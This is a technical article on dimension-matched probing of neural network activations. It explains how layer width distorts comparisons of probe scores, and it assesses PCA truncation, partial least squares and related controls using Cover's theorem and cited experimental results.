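# Dimension-Matched Probing: PCA Truncation, Random Projection and k-Sparse Probes

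## Why layer width distorts comparisons of probe scores

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether the network represents some property of its input, such as the tense of a verb or the language of a document. The network stays frozen while the probe learns. If the probe predicts the property on new examples, the activations carry information about it in a form simple enough for the probe to use.

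Researchers also use probe scores to compare networks, for example to ask whether a large language model represents verb tense better than a small one. But larger models usually have wider layers, so the probe on the larger model receives more numbers for each example, and a classifier with more inputs can score higher or lower for that reason alone. Dimension-matched probing means giving both probes the same number of inputs before comparing their scores.

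### What a linear probe reads

Most probes are linear. Write the activations at one layer, for one input, as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the layer's width. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant $b$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

This probe is a logistic regression, and its output $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the input has the property. Training searches for a hyperplane (a flat surface of $d-1$ dimensions) that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. For a property with a numerical value, such as the depth of a word in a syntax tree, linear regression is used instead, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the probe predicts. Either probe has $d$ weights and one constant to adjust, so the width of the layer determines the size of the probe.

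The preference for linear probes rests on a guess that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is natural to expect because models consist largely of matrix multiplications and elementwise nonlinearities.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, offers two common places to read. One is the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Every attention layer and every multi-layer perceptron (MLP) takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it. The other place is inside an MLP. Leaving attention aside, an MLP takes the stream vector $h$ and computes

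$$a = g(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\gamma$ normalises the vector and $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries of $a$ are the neurons. Because $g$ treats them one by one, they form what the field calls a privileged basis, and a single neuron is more likely to mean something by itself than a single coordinate of the residual stream. If the stream has width $d$, the MLP usually has $4d$ neurons.

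Gurnee and colleagues probed seven of the Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The residual stream is 512 numbers wide in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest, and the number of neurons per layer grows from 2,048 to 16,384. A probe on either the residual stream or a layer's neurons therefore has eight times as many weights in the largest model as in the smallest.

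### Cover's formula for random labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how much freedom those extra weights give a linear classifier when there is nothing real to find. Place $n$ points in a space of $d$ dimensions and colour each one black or white by the toss of a coin. What is the chance that some hyperplane through the origin separates the colours perfectly? Cover assumed only that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The answer then depends on nothing but $n$ and $d$. In the form that Prüser, Kondor and Engel (2021), in *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry*, give it, the number of separable colourings and the chance of getting one are

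$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}, \qquad P(n,d) = \frac{C(n,d)}{2^n}$$

The proof is short, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, goes through it step by step. Start with $n$ points and add one more. Take any colouring of the old points that some hyperplane separates. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, and the old colouring gives rise to two separable colourings of the enlarged set. If no separating hyperplane can pass through it, only one colour is possible for the new point and the old colouring gives rise to one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so exactly $C(n,d-1)$ of the old colourings count double. Hence

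$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

A single point has two colourings, both separable. Repeating the step from there gives the sum of binomial coefficients. For three points in a plane, the formula gives $2(1+2) = 6$ separable colourings out of 8.

Perfect separation is certain whenever $n \le d$. The chance is exactly one half at $n = 2d$, and the passage from near-certainty to near-impossibility around that point grows sharper as $d$ increases. For 2,000 randomly labelled examples the change therefore comes at about 1,000 inputs:

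| Inputs to the probe | Chance that 2,000 random labels are perfectly separable |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| 768 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 1,024 | 0.86 |
| 2,048 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 1 |

(The constant $b$ in a probe works like one additional input. It moves the middle value to 0.87 and changes nothing of substance.)

A probe on the residual stream of the largest Pythia model can fit any labelling of 2,000 examples, while a probe on the smallest model's residual stream has almost no chance of fitting a random one. Their training accuracies would therefore differ greatly even if the labels were meaningless. The choice of activations within a model also matters. The smallest model has 2,048 neurons per layer, so a probe on those neurons can fit any labelling of the same 2,000 examples.

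Real activations behave much as the formula predicts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear classifiers on 48 prompts, half about topics that are politically sensitive in China and half matched controls. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 activation values per layer, training accuracy was 100% at every layer Frank probed. It was also 100% for telling food from technology. When Frank randomly shuffled the political labels 200 times, the classifier still reached 100% training accuracy at every layer from layer 3 on. This is a single-author preprint with very few prompts, but the small set suits this purpose, since 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions lie far inside the region where Cover's formula gives a separation probability of 1.

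The formula assumes that the points are in general position, and data with low-dimensional structure usually violate that assumption. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that if the points span only $r$ dimensions, the number of separable labellings is at most $C(n,r)$, however many coordinates each point has. A layer of width 4,096 whose activations span only a 600-dimensional subspace would give a probe no more freedom than a layer of width 600. Width is therefore an upper limit on a probe's freedom. It is harder to say how far real layers fall below that limit, because a direction counts in full in the theorem even if the data hardly vary along it.

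### Few labels and the choice of penalty

Cover's count applies to the training set. Random labels contain no pattern that generalises to held-out examples, and when Frank repeated the shuffling test with cross-validation, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. With the true labels, accuracy was between 73% and 100% across eight models. Competent studies report held-out scores for this reason, but extra inputs still affect a held-out score. Whether they raise or lower it depends on the number of labels and how the researcher constrains the weights.

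With few labels, extra inputs can lower a probe's score. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compares a one-input baseline with a linear probe on 512 features from a layer of a model that generates human movement. The baseline's score barely depends on the amount of training data, and the 512-feature probe overtakes it only somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. For one property, dynamic balance, a tuned probe on the layer scored 0.617 with 25 training prompts, 0.773 with 50 and 0.863 with 200, while the baseline already scored 0.783 with 25. The layer held the same information throughout, but a researcher who stopped at 25 prompts would have concluded that it held less than the baseline's single input.

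When two models of different width are probed with the same 2,000 examples, the probe has about four examples per input at $d = 512$ but only about half an example per input at $d = 4{,}096$. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give reason to think that this ratio matters more than the raw number of examples. Their theory of penalised logistic regression, for idealised Gaussian data, predicts that held-out accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. They tested this by training probes on subsamples of real activations in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and predicted and measured accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90 at the best penalty setting. However, they varied the number of examples at a fixed width, so the experiment does not directly show the effect of changing the width.

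The penalty is the second source of distortion. When the training examples are perfectly separable, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up a separating set of weights always lowers the loss. The standard fix is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss. The researcher must choose $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed $\lambda$ with one tuned on validation data, over six language models and six datasets, and found that tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers.

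A uniform gain of that size would leave comparisons between models intact. The gain was not uniform. On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labelled for hate speech, the choice of penalty reverses the ranking of three Qwen 2.5 models, each wider than the one before:

| Model | Accuracy with fixed penalty (%) | Accuracy with tuned penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.7 | 73.0 |
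| Qwen 32B | 66.3 | 74.0 |

These are averages over all layers, and the best layers show the same reversal. With the fixed penalty, hate speech appears to become harder to read as the models grow, but with the tuned penalty it becomes easier. The two Llama models in the study, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, show no reversal, since the larger model scores higher under both settings. The models also differ in depth and training, so we can't attribute the Qwen result to width alone. Still, both settings use the same activations in each row, so the opposite trends come entirely from how the researchers fitted the probe.

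### What a wider model may really have

Even when a study uses plenty of labels, a tuned penalty and held-out scores, the wider model may still score higher. One possible reason is that it contains more information. For example, the narrower model may have discarded the verb's tense, so that no classifier could recover it. Another possible reason is that both models encode tense, but a single direction separates past from present in the wider model, while only a nonlinear classifier could separate them in the narrower one. In both cases the scores reflect a difference in what the models represent or how they represent it, which is what the study set out to measure.

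A probe on a wider model may score higher only because it has more weights to fit. If we append 3,584 columns of random noise to the 512 activation values of the smallest Pythia model, the probe has 4,096 inputs, as many as a probe on a much wider model. It can then fit any labelling of 2,000 training examples, although the noise carries no information about the text. Dimension matching aims to remove the effect of these extra inputs. This is hard to do without also removing real differences between the models.

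Linear readability can rise with width even in a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this in a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They drew pairs of numbers, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results into a small network with random, untrained weights. They then used a linear probe to recover the original pair from the network's output. The probe did poorly when the network was very narrow, but $R^2$ climbed steadily as the network widened, even though the input carried the same two numbers at every width. By a width of about 100, $R^2$ was close to 1, as good as for a network trained on the task.

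The probe found real information in the wide random network, but this result is not evidence about training. An untrained network of the same width is the obvious baseline for a claim that a larger model has *learned* a better representation, and dimension matching does not replace it. Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the two numbers. At a width of 1,024, this regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but stayed near 0.2 for the untrained one. Most of the variation in the untrained network's activations had no linear relation to the two numbers, even though a probe could recover both numbers perfectly.

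### Measured effects of representation size

The concern about representation size is older than the probing of large language models. In 2019, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer varied the representation size of self-supervised vision models separately from the width of the network. The same year, Eger and colleagues addressed size in comparisons of sentence embeddings, the vectors that represent whole sentences.

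More recently, in *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual probe by predicting a model's activations from known features of the input. They grouped the features into blocks, including one of 25 acoustic measurements, one of syntactic labels, and a 100-dimensional word embedding that represents the word's identity and meaning. To measure a block's contribution, they fit a ridge regression on all the blocks, refit it without that block, and took the increase in unexplained variance.

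The word-embedding block has four times as many dimensions as the acoustic block. To test how much this mattered, the researchers reduced the word-embedding block to its leading principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and repeated the measurement on wav2vec2-base, a speech model. The block kept on average about 57% of its contribution with 25 components, which matches the number of acoustic measurements, and about 29% with 10. They conclude that a substantial part of the block's measured contribution reflects its dimensionality, and they trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features.

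The figures show that the number of dimensions can change a result substantially, but it is less clear that the change is an artefact, because cutting 100 dimensions to 25 also discards information about words. In another control in the same paper, Shen and colleagues shuffled the rows of a feature block, which keeps the number of inputs constant but breaks every link between the block and the activations. The unexplained variance was close to what they got by deleting the block, so with some 230,000 training and test examples, meaningless inputs barely improved the regression. They shuffled speaker, phonetic and acoustic features but not the word embeddings, so the inference is not certain, but the missing 43% seems to come more from lost information about words than from having fewer inputs to fit with.

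The same ambiguity arises whenever a researcher shrinks an ordinary probe's input, because a lower score may mean that the shrinking removed the artefact or that it removed the information. Researchers use three techniques to match inputs, and each discards something different. PCA truncation replaces each activation vector with its coordinates along the $m$ directions of greatest variance, where $m$ is a shared dimension no larger than the width of the narrower model. Random projection multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix with $m$ outputs, which the researcher draws without looking at the data or the labels. A $k$-sparse probe keeps the original neurons but allows at most $k$ non-zero weights, so it uses at most $k$ neurons however wide the layer is.

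## PCA truncation and the directions it drops

PCA truncation uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the $m$ directions with the most variance, so layers of width 512 and 4,096 can each supply, for example, 64 inputs. The low-variance directions it drops count as much as any others in Cover's theorem. However, PCA does not use the labels, so it can also remove the direction that the probe needs.

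### Fitting the components and training the probe

The researcher carries out these steps separately for each model:

1. Collect the activation vectors for the training examples and subtract their mean $\mu$ from each one.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred vectors. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.
3. Put the $m$ components with the largest eigenvalues into the rows of an $m \times d$ matrix $W$.
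4. Convert every training vector $x$ to $z = W(x-\mu)$ and train the probe on $z$.
5. Convert the test vectors with the same $\mu$ and $W$, and score the probe on them.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) used this procedure with $m = 64$ in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* to study whether language models distinguish rhetorical questions from questions that seek information. They fitted a separate PCA for every combination of dataset, model and input format. Models of different widths could not share a PCA because their activation vectors have different numbers of entries. The first component of one model need not correspond to the first component of another, so we can compare the scores of matched probes but not their individual weights.

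Fitting PCA on the training split alone prevents test examples from influencing which directions PCA keeps. With cross-validation, PCA therefore has to be refitted in every fold, as Kazei (2026) does for a probe on 16 components in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Leaking test activations into PCA does less harm than leaking test labels, but it can still inflate the score when there are few examples.

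A related problem arises when PCA uses more training data than the probe. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted PCA on a full training set, then trained probes on small subsets of it to see how few examples the probes needed. They acknowledge that someone with only those few examples could not have fitted the same PCA, so they repeated the experiment without PCA and found the same pattern.

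The number of training examples also limits $m$. After centring, $n$ examples span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so the smaller of Yao and colleagues' two datasets, with 384 training examples, has at most 383 components with any variance. A probe on all 383 could separate the training examples as easily as a probe on the whole layer, so truncation restricts the probe only when $m$ is well below $n$. With 64 components and 384 random labels, the chance of perfect separation is below $10^{-40}$ by Cover's formula, whatever the original width. The formula still applies after truncation because PCA doesn't use the labels to choose its directions.

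### Carrying the weights back to the full space

A probe on the retained coordinates computes the score $w_z^\top z + b$. Yao and colleagues substitute $z = W(x-\mu)$ to express the same probe in the original activation space:

$$w_x = W^\top w_z, \qquad b_x = b - w_x^\top \mu$$

The new weights give every example exactly the same score as before. They are a single direction in the $d$-dimensional space, built from the $m$ retained components, so they give zero weight to anything perpendicular to those components.

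The rows of $W$ are orthonormal, so $w_x$ and $w_z$ have the same length and the ridge penalty is the same for both. PCA truncation is therefore equivalent to training a ridge-penalised probe on the whole layer with its weight vector constrained to the retained subspace.

Ridge by itself already discourages the use of low-variance directions. In linear regression it multiplies the coefficient along component $i$ by

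$$\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where $s_i^2$ is the sum of the squared training coordinates along that component. This factor shrinks gradually as the variance falls. PCA truncation replaces it with 1 for the first $m$ components and 0 for all the others.

Restricting probes to the top principal components can also affect comparisons between their directions. Yao and colleagues trained probes on two datasets, one from Twitter and one from Reddit, and mapped the weights back to the full space. The cosine similarity between the two directions was typically 0.2 to 0.4, which they take as evidence that no single direction represents rhetorical questions. But each probe could use only the top 64 principal components of its own dataset, and the leading components of the two datasets were largely misaligned. This misalignment limits how similar the two directions can be, so truncation may account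 for part of the disagreement.

### A useful direction with little variance

Suppose activations vary independently along eleven directions. Ten of them reflect things like topic and document length, have a variance of 100 each, and are unrelated to the label. Along the eleventh, positive examples average $+1$ and negative examples average $-1$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. A probe on all eleven directions can give the first ten zero weight and place its threshold at zero on the eleventh. The threshold is two standard deviations from either mean, so the probe classifies about 97.7% of examples correctly.

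If PCA keeps ten components, it drops the eleventh direction, which has the lowest variance. That variance is 1.25, with 0.25 from within the classes and 1 from the gap between them. The ten remaining components hold 99.9% of the total variance, but the probe performs at chance on them.

By contrast, ridge regression would keep 99.9% of the coefficient along the eleventh direction with 1,000 examples and $\lambda = 1$.

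More generally, take two equally common classes with Gaussian activations that vary independently along the components. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the class means along component $i$ and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation within each class. The best linear probe on the first $m$ components then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}\right)$$

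where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap is worth more to the probe when $\sigma_i$ is small. PCA, however, ranks components by $\sigma_i^2 + \Delta_i^2/4$, so a small $\sigma_i$ moves a component down the list. PCA is sure to keep a useful direction only if the gap between the classes is wide enough to produce a large variance of its own.

Statisticians knew of this problem long before anyone probed language models. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982), Ian Jolliffe warned that low-variance components can be as important for prediction as high-variance ones.

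Real activations can fall between the two extremes. Kazei probed Qwen3-1.7B, a small model of width 2,048, on 549 questions that it either refused or answered wrongly, to predict which it would do. At the last layer, the line joining the two class means lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two principal components. In a control accompanying a map of the activations at layer 18 of 28, a probe on two components alone reached 86.9% accuracy, against 73.2% for always guessing the more common class. The label clearly affected high-variance directions in this case.

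But the direction that the trained probe found at the last layer did not lie in the plane of the first two components, so two components would have been too few to find it. It was 63° away from the line joining the means and drew on components with less variance. Kazei used 16 components and reports, based on a sweep from 4 to 64, that the results are not specific to that choice.

### Equal m and unequal treatment

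Two probes given the same number of components can retain different shares of their models' variance. Suppose that in both models the variance of the $i$-th component is proportional to $1/i$. Then 64 components hold about 70% of the variance at width 512 but only about 53% at width 4,096, because the wider layer has a longer tail. Real models also differ in how fast their variances decline, which can enlarge or reverse this difference. A researcher could match the share of variance instead, but the probes would then have different numbers of inputs. The eleven-direction example also shows that the retained components can hold a very high share of the variance but no information about the label.

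A few extreme activation values can make the share of variance even less meaningful. For example, in a layer of 1,000 independent coordinates, where one has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the first component is nearly identical to the extreme coordinate and holds about 91% of the variance. In a model without such a coordinate, the first component may reflect a pattern across hundreds of neurons, but it still counts as one input, just as the extreme coordinate does.

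Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, indicate how much extreme coordinates can matter. They used a difference-of-means probe to test whether a model's activations reveal if an answer is factually correct. The probe needs no training beyond averaging. It scores each new example by how far it lies along the vector from the mean of the incorrect answers to the mean of the correct ones.

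They ran it on the original activations and again after standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Original activations | Standardised activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.469 | 0.719 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.729 | 0.746 |
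| Qwen2 7B | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.857 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.904 | 0.910 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 to coordinates with very large values. These coordinates must also vary a lot between examples, because a large constant value would cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. They would therefore dominate the first components of a PCA. The other four models gained less than 2 points, however, so truncating without standardising would hurt some models' results far more than others' and distort comparisons between them.

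If the researcher standardises first, PCA works on correlations instead of covariances. Every coordinate has a variance of 1, so a component can have a large variance only if many coordinates move together. In the layer of 1,000 coordinates, the extreme one falls from 91% of the variance to 0.1%. The formula for carrying the weights back gains one factor. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, then

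$$z = W D^{-1}(x-\mu), \qquad w_x = D^{-1} W^\top w_z$$

Standardising the coordinates before PCA inflates those that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. It also makes the result depend on the coordinate system. Rotating all the activations doesn't change the scores from ordinary PCA truncation, but it does change which coordinates are standardised and therefore which components come first. This dependence is easier to accept for neurons, which form a privileged basis, than for the residual stream.

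Standardising also adds no information about which direction carries the label. In the eleven-direction example, if each direction were a coordinate, all eleven would have a variance of 1 after standardising, and which one PCA dropped would depend on chance fluctuations in the sample.

### What truncation costs within one model

The simplest way to measure how much truncation reduces a probe's performance is to probe the same model with and without it. Yao and colleagues did this for difference-of-means probes and found that reducing the activations to 64 components changed AUROC by less than one percentage point at every layer and in every model they compared. They then also used 64 components for their trained probes, which were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

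The test is less reassuring for trained probes than it looks. A difference-of-means probe weights each direction by the gap between the class means, without adjusting for variance. In the eleven-direction example, with 1,000 training examples, small accidental gaps along the ten noisy directions would outweigh the real gap along the eleventh. The probe would classify only about 54% of new examples correctly even with all eleven directions available. Dropping the eleventh would lower its accuracy by 4 percentage points, but would lower a well-trained probe's accuracy by almost 48.

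The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of the rhetorical questions. On the Twitter dataset, the trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with about 0.8 for the difference of means in deeper layers, and the cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was mostly below 0.7. The trained probes evidently used information that the difference of means did not, and some of that information may also lie outside the first 64 components.

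Yao and colleagues also argue that the components after the 64th must hold only a minor fraction of the variance, because the 64th explains well below 1%. But in the dataset with 384 training examples, 319 components could follow the 64th. If each held 0.1% of the variance, together they would hold almost a third.

Quaremba and colleagues ran the more informative test, because they removed PCA from trained probes. Their probes distinguish machine-generated from human-written text using the activations of Llama 3 8B. At each layer they kept 100 of 4,096 components, or 2.4%. One version trains a logistic regression at every layer and averages the scores. They trained on 1,500 texts at a time and tested on 500. The benchmark that proved hardest covers four writing tasks, and the layer-averaged probe had these AUROC scores on it:

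| Components per layer | First paragraph | Paragraph extension | Summary | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.776 |
| 50 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.978 | 0.896 |
| 250 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.906 |
| No PCA | 0.987 | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.910 |

Probes on 10 components score up to 12 points lower than probes on 100. Beyond 100 the scores nearly level off, and Quaremba and colleagues conclude that probes perform almost identically with and without PCA. The probe without PCA still scores highest in every column. On the first-paragraph task, going from 100 to 250 components adds 0.3 points and going from 250 to the whole layer adds 1.3, so some of the useful information lies in directions ranked below the 250th.

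The second version of the probe is a single logistic regression on the PCA components of all 32 layers together. Removing PCA raises the number of inputs from 3,200 to 131,072 for the same 1,500 training texts, yet AUROC rises by 1.2 to 3.1 points on the four tasks. The ridge penalty evidently kept the extra inputs from causing severe overfitting, and PCA was discarding more signal than noise.

On twelve other test sets, the differences were at most 0.6 points for the layer-averaged probe and 1.7 points for the single regression. PCA sometimes improved the score. On Russian social media posts, for example, the layer-averaged probe scored 0.921 with PCA and 0.915 without. Four of the twelve sets are uninformative because the probes scored 1.000 with and without PCA.

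A loss of one or two points hardly matters to someone building a detector, and PCA saves a good deal of memory, but the loss matters more when comparing models. When Quaremba and colleagues replaced Llama 8B with Llama 3B on the same four tasks, the layer-averaged score changed by at most 1.2 points. Removing PCA for the 8B model changed it by 0.7 to 1.6 points. If truncation lowers one model's score by a point more than another's, that alone could produce or hide a difference of the size a researcher is looking for.

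### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) also reduces the activations to a few coordinates, but it uses the labels to choose them. PCA looks for directions of high variance, while PLS looks for directions with high covariance between the activations and the label. If $X$ is the matrix of centred training activations and $y$ the vector of centred labels, the first PLS direction is

$$v_1 \propto X^\top y$$

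The researcher computes each example's coordinate along $v_1$, subtracts from $X$ everything this coordinate predicts linearly, and repeats the calculation on the remainder to get the next direction. After $m$ rounds, the researcher trains the probe on the $m$ coordinates.

For a yes-or-no label, $X^\top y$ is proportional to the difference between the two class means, so a probe using a single PLS component is the same as the difference-of-means probe. Cho and colleagues' results confirm this. Their scores for one PLS component and for the difference of means on standardised activations agree to three decimal places in all nine models for which they report both.

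They tested PLS on eleven models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They kept all the answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold, fitted the standardisation and PLS on the training folds only, and varied the number of components from 1 to 32. These are the AUROC scores for five of the models:

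| Model | 1 component | 3 components | 8 components | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

Probe performance peaked at between 2 and 8 components for all eleven models and then declined. Cho and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness occupies a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions, but the decline looks more like overfitting. A linear probe combines its PLS components into a single direction in the full space, however many it uses, and each additional component lets that direction fit the training labels more closely.

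The choice of $m$ also affects the ranking of models. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2 1.5B score almost the same with three components, but Qwen leads by 4 points with eight.

Cho and colleagues state that PLS outperforms unsupervised reduction on all eleven models. Their explanation is that the orientation of a subspace matters more than its size, as in the eleven-direction example. They do not tabulate scores for PCA, so it is unclear how large the advantage is. Their detailed comparison is with linear discriminant analysis, a supervised method that picks the single direction with the widest gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. Five PLS components beat it by 8 to 22 points across nine models, and even one PLS component beat it every time. Discriminant analysis is a fairly weak baseline here because it has to estimate how every pair of coordinates varies together, which is difficult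 with so few examples per dimension.

PLS also helped when the test data came from a different source. Cho and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2 7B's activations for TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets. With all 3,584 activation values, the probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on science questions, 0.47 on common-sense questions and 0.69 on fact verification. With five PLS components, the AUROCs were 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79, respectively.

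However, PLS has a serious weakness when used to match models of different width. It searches the whole layer for directions that fit the labels, and a wider layer offers more of them. Suppose the activations are pure Gaussian noise and $n = 2{,}000$ examples have random labels. At width $d$, a single PLS component then has a training accuracy of about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$, because each example's own contribution to $X^\top y$ pushes its score towards its own label. That gives 69% at width 512 and 92% at width 4,096. A single principal component would stay close to 50% at either width.

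Both PLS probes would be at chance on new examples, so held-out scores would reveal the overfitting in this extreme case. With real activations, the PLS direction would mix signal with accidental fit, in proportions that still depend on the layer's width. Two PLS probes with the same $m$ have the same number of inputs, but PLS selects them from a larger space in the wider layer.

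## Comparisons of model size made after PCA truncation

If a larger model still scores higher when both probes receive the same number of principal components, the number of inputs can't explain the difference. A change in the models' ranking is harder to interpret, because truncation may have discarded more information from one model than from the other.

### Place and time in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) was an early paper to use PCA truncation on models of several sizes. It tested whether a language model's activations reveal where a place is or when something happened. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, historical figures and creative works, along with news headlines, through three Llama 2 models. They then trained ridge regressions on the residual stream at the end of each name to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The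 residual stream's width grows from 4,096 in the 7B model to 8,192 in the 70B model. The six datasets contain between 19,838 and 39,585 names each, which is only about 2 to 10 names per input dimension.

With the full activations, $R^2$ on held-out names rose with model size on every dataset:

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
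| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that probes with thousands of weights could memorise a lot, so they retrained them on the leading principal components, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than $R^2$. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, while $R^2$ also depends on their values. They concluded that place and time account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the additional components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years.

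This is good evidence against memorisation, since a dozen weights can't store the locations of tens of thousands of places. It doesn't settle whether the 70B model does better because it is wider. Gurnee and Tegmark plot a curve for each model but draw no conclusion about how the models rank at a given number of components.

In a check that is more informative about the lead, they trained probes without any examples from one country, state, borough, century, decade or year, then tested them on the missing block. The error for each name was the share of all names that the probe placed closer to the correct answer than the name itself, so lower is better and 0.5 is random. The 70B model had the lowest error on five of the six datasets. On headlines, the error fell from 0.264 for the 7B model to 0.200 for the 70B model. The exception was the world map, where the errors were 0.170, 0.156 and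 0.164 from the smallest model to the largest. A probe can't have memorised the places in a country it never saw, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the lead. However, these probes used the full width of each model.

### Shared neighbours in two sky surveys

Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, tested a trend with model size using embeddings of the same dimension. They used images of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two surveys, the Legacy Survey and Hyper Suprime-Cam, which differ in depth, resolution and colour filters. They embedded every image with sixteen image models from five families, ranging from roughly 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

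The question was whether a model groups the objects in the same way in both surveys. For each object $i$, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours among the Legacy embeddings, $N_L(i)$, and its ten nearest among the Hyper Suprime-Cam embeddings, $N_H(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_L(i)\cap N_H(i)|}{10}$$

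They computed it on 3,277 held-out objects. Two random lists would share $10/3{,}276$, or about 0.3%, of their neighbours.

Hoy and colleagues computed the score before and after using a ridge regression to translate the Legacy embeddings into the other survey's space. They trained the regression on the remaining 13,107 objects. It predicts a whole embedding and uses no labels, so it is not a probe in the usual sense. But it raises the same concern about width, since a translation between two embeddings of width $d$ has $d^2$ weights and $d$ constants to fit. Translation raised the average score from 0.022 to 0.042, or from 0.22 shared neighbours out of ten to 0.42.

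To see whether translation helped larger models more, they fitted a straight line to the scores in each family $F$, with the logarithm of the parameter count on the horizontal axis. They did this with and without translation, subtracted the slopes, and averaged over the five families:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_F \left(\beta_F^{\text{translated}} - \beta_F^{\text{original}}\right)$$

With the full embeddings, $T$ was 0.00721, so a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.0072 more to the translated score than to the original, or about 0.07 of a neighbour.

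The researchers then reduced each survey's embeddings to 256 principal components, fitting PCA on the training objects only, so the translation had 65,792 coefficients for every model. $T$ was 0.00864 and positive in all five families, so extra coordinates alone do not explain the trend. Truncation did not clearly strengthen it, though. When they resampled the test objects, the 95% interval for the full-width value was 0.0034 to 0.0111, which easily includes 0.00864.

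Hoy and colleagues give the models' sizes as parameter counts, not embedding widths, so it is unclear how much difference the control made for each model. If the embeddings in a model family hardly widen as the models grow, width could not have produced much of a trend.

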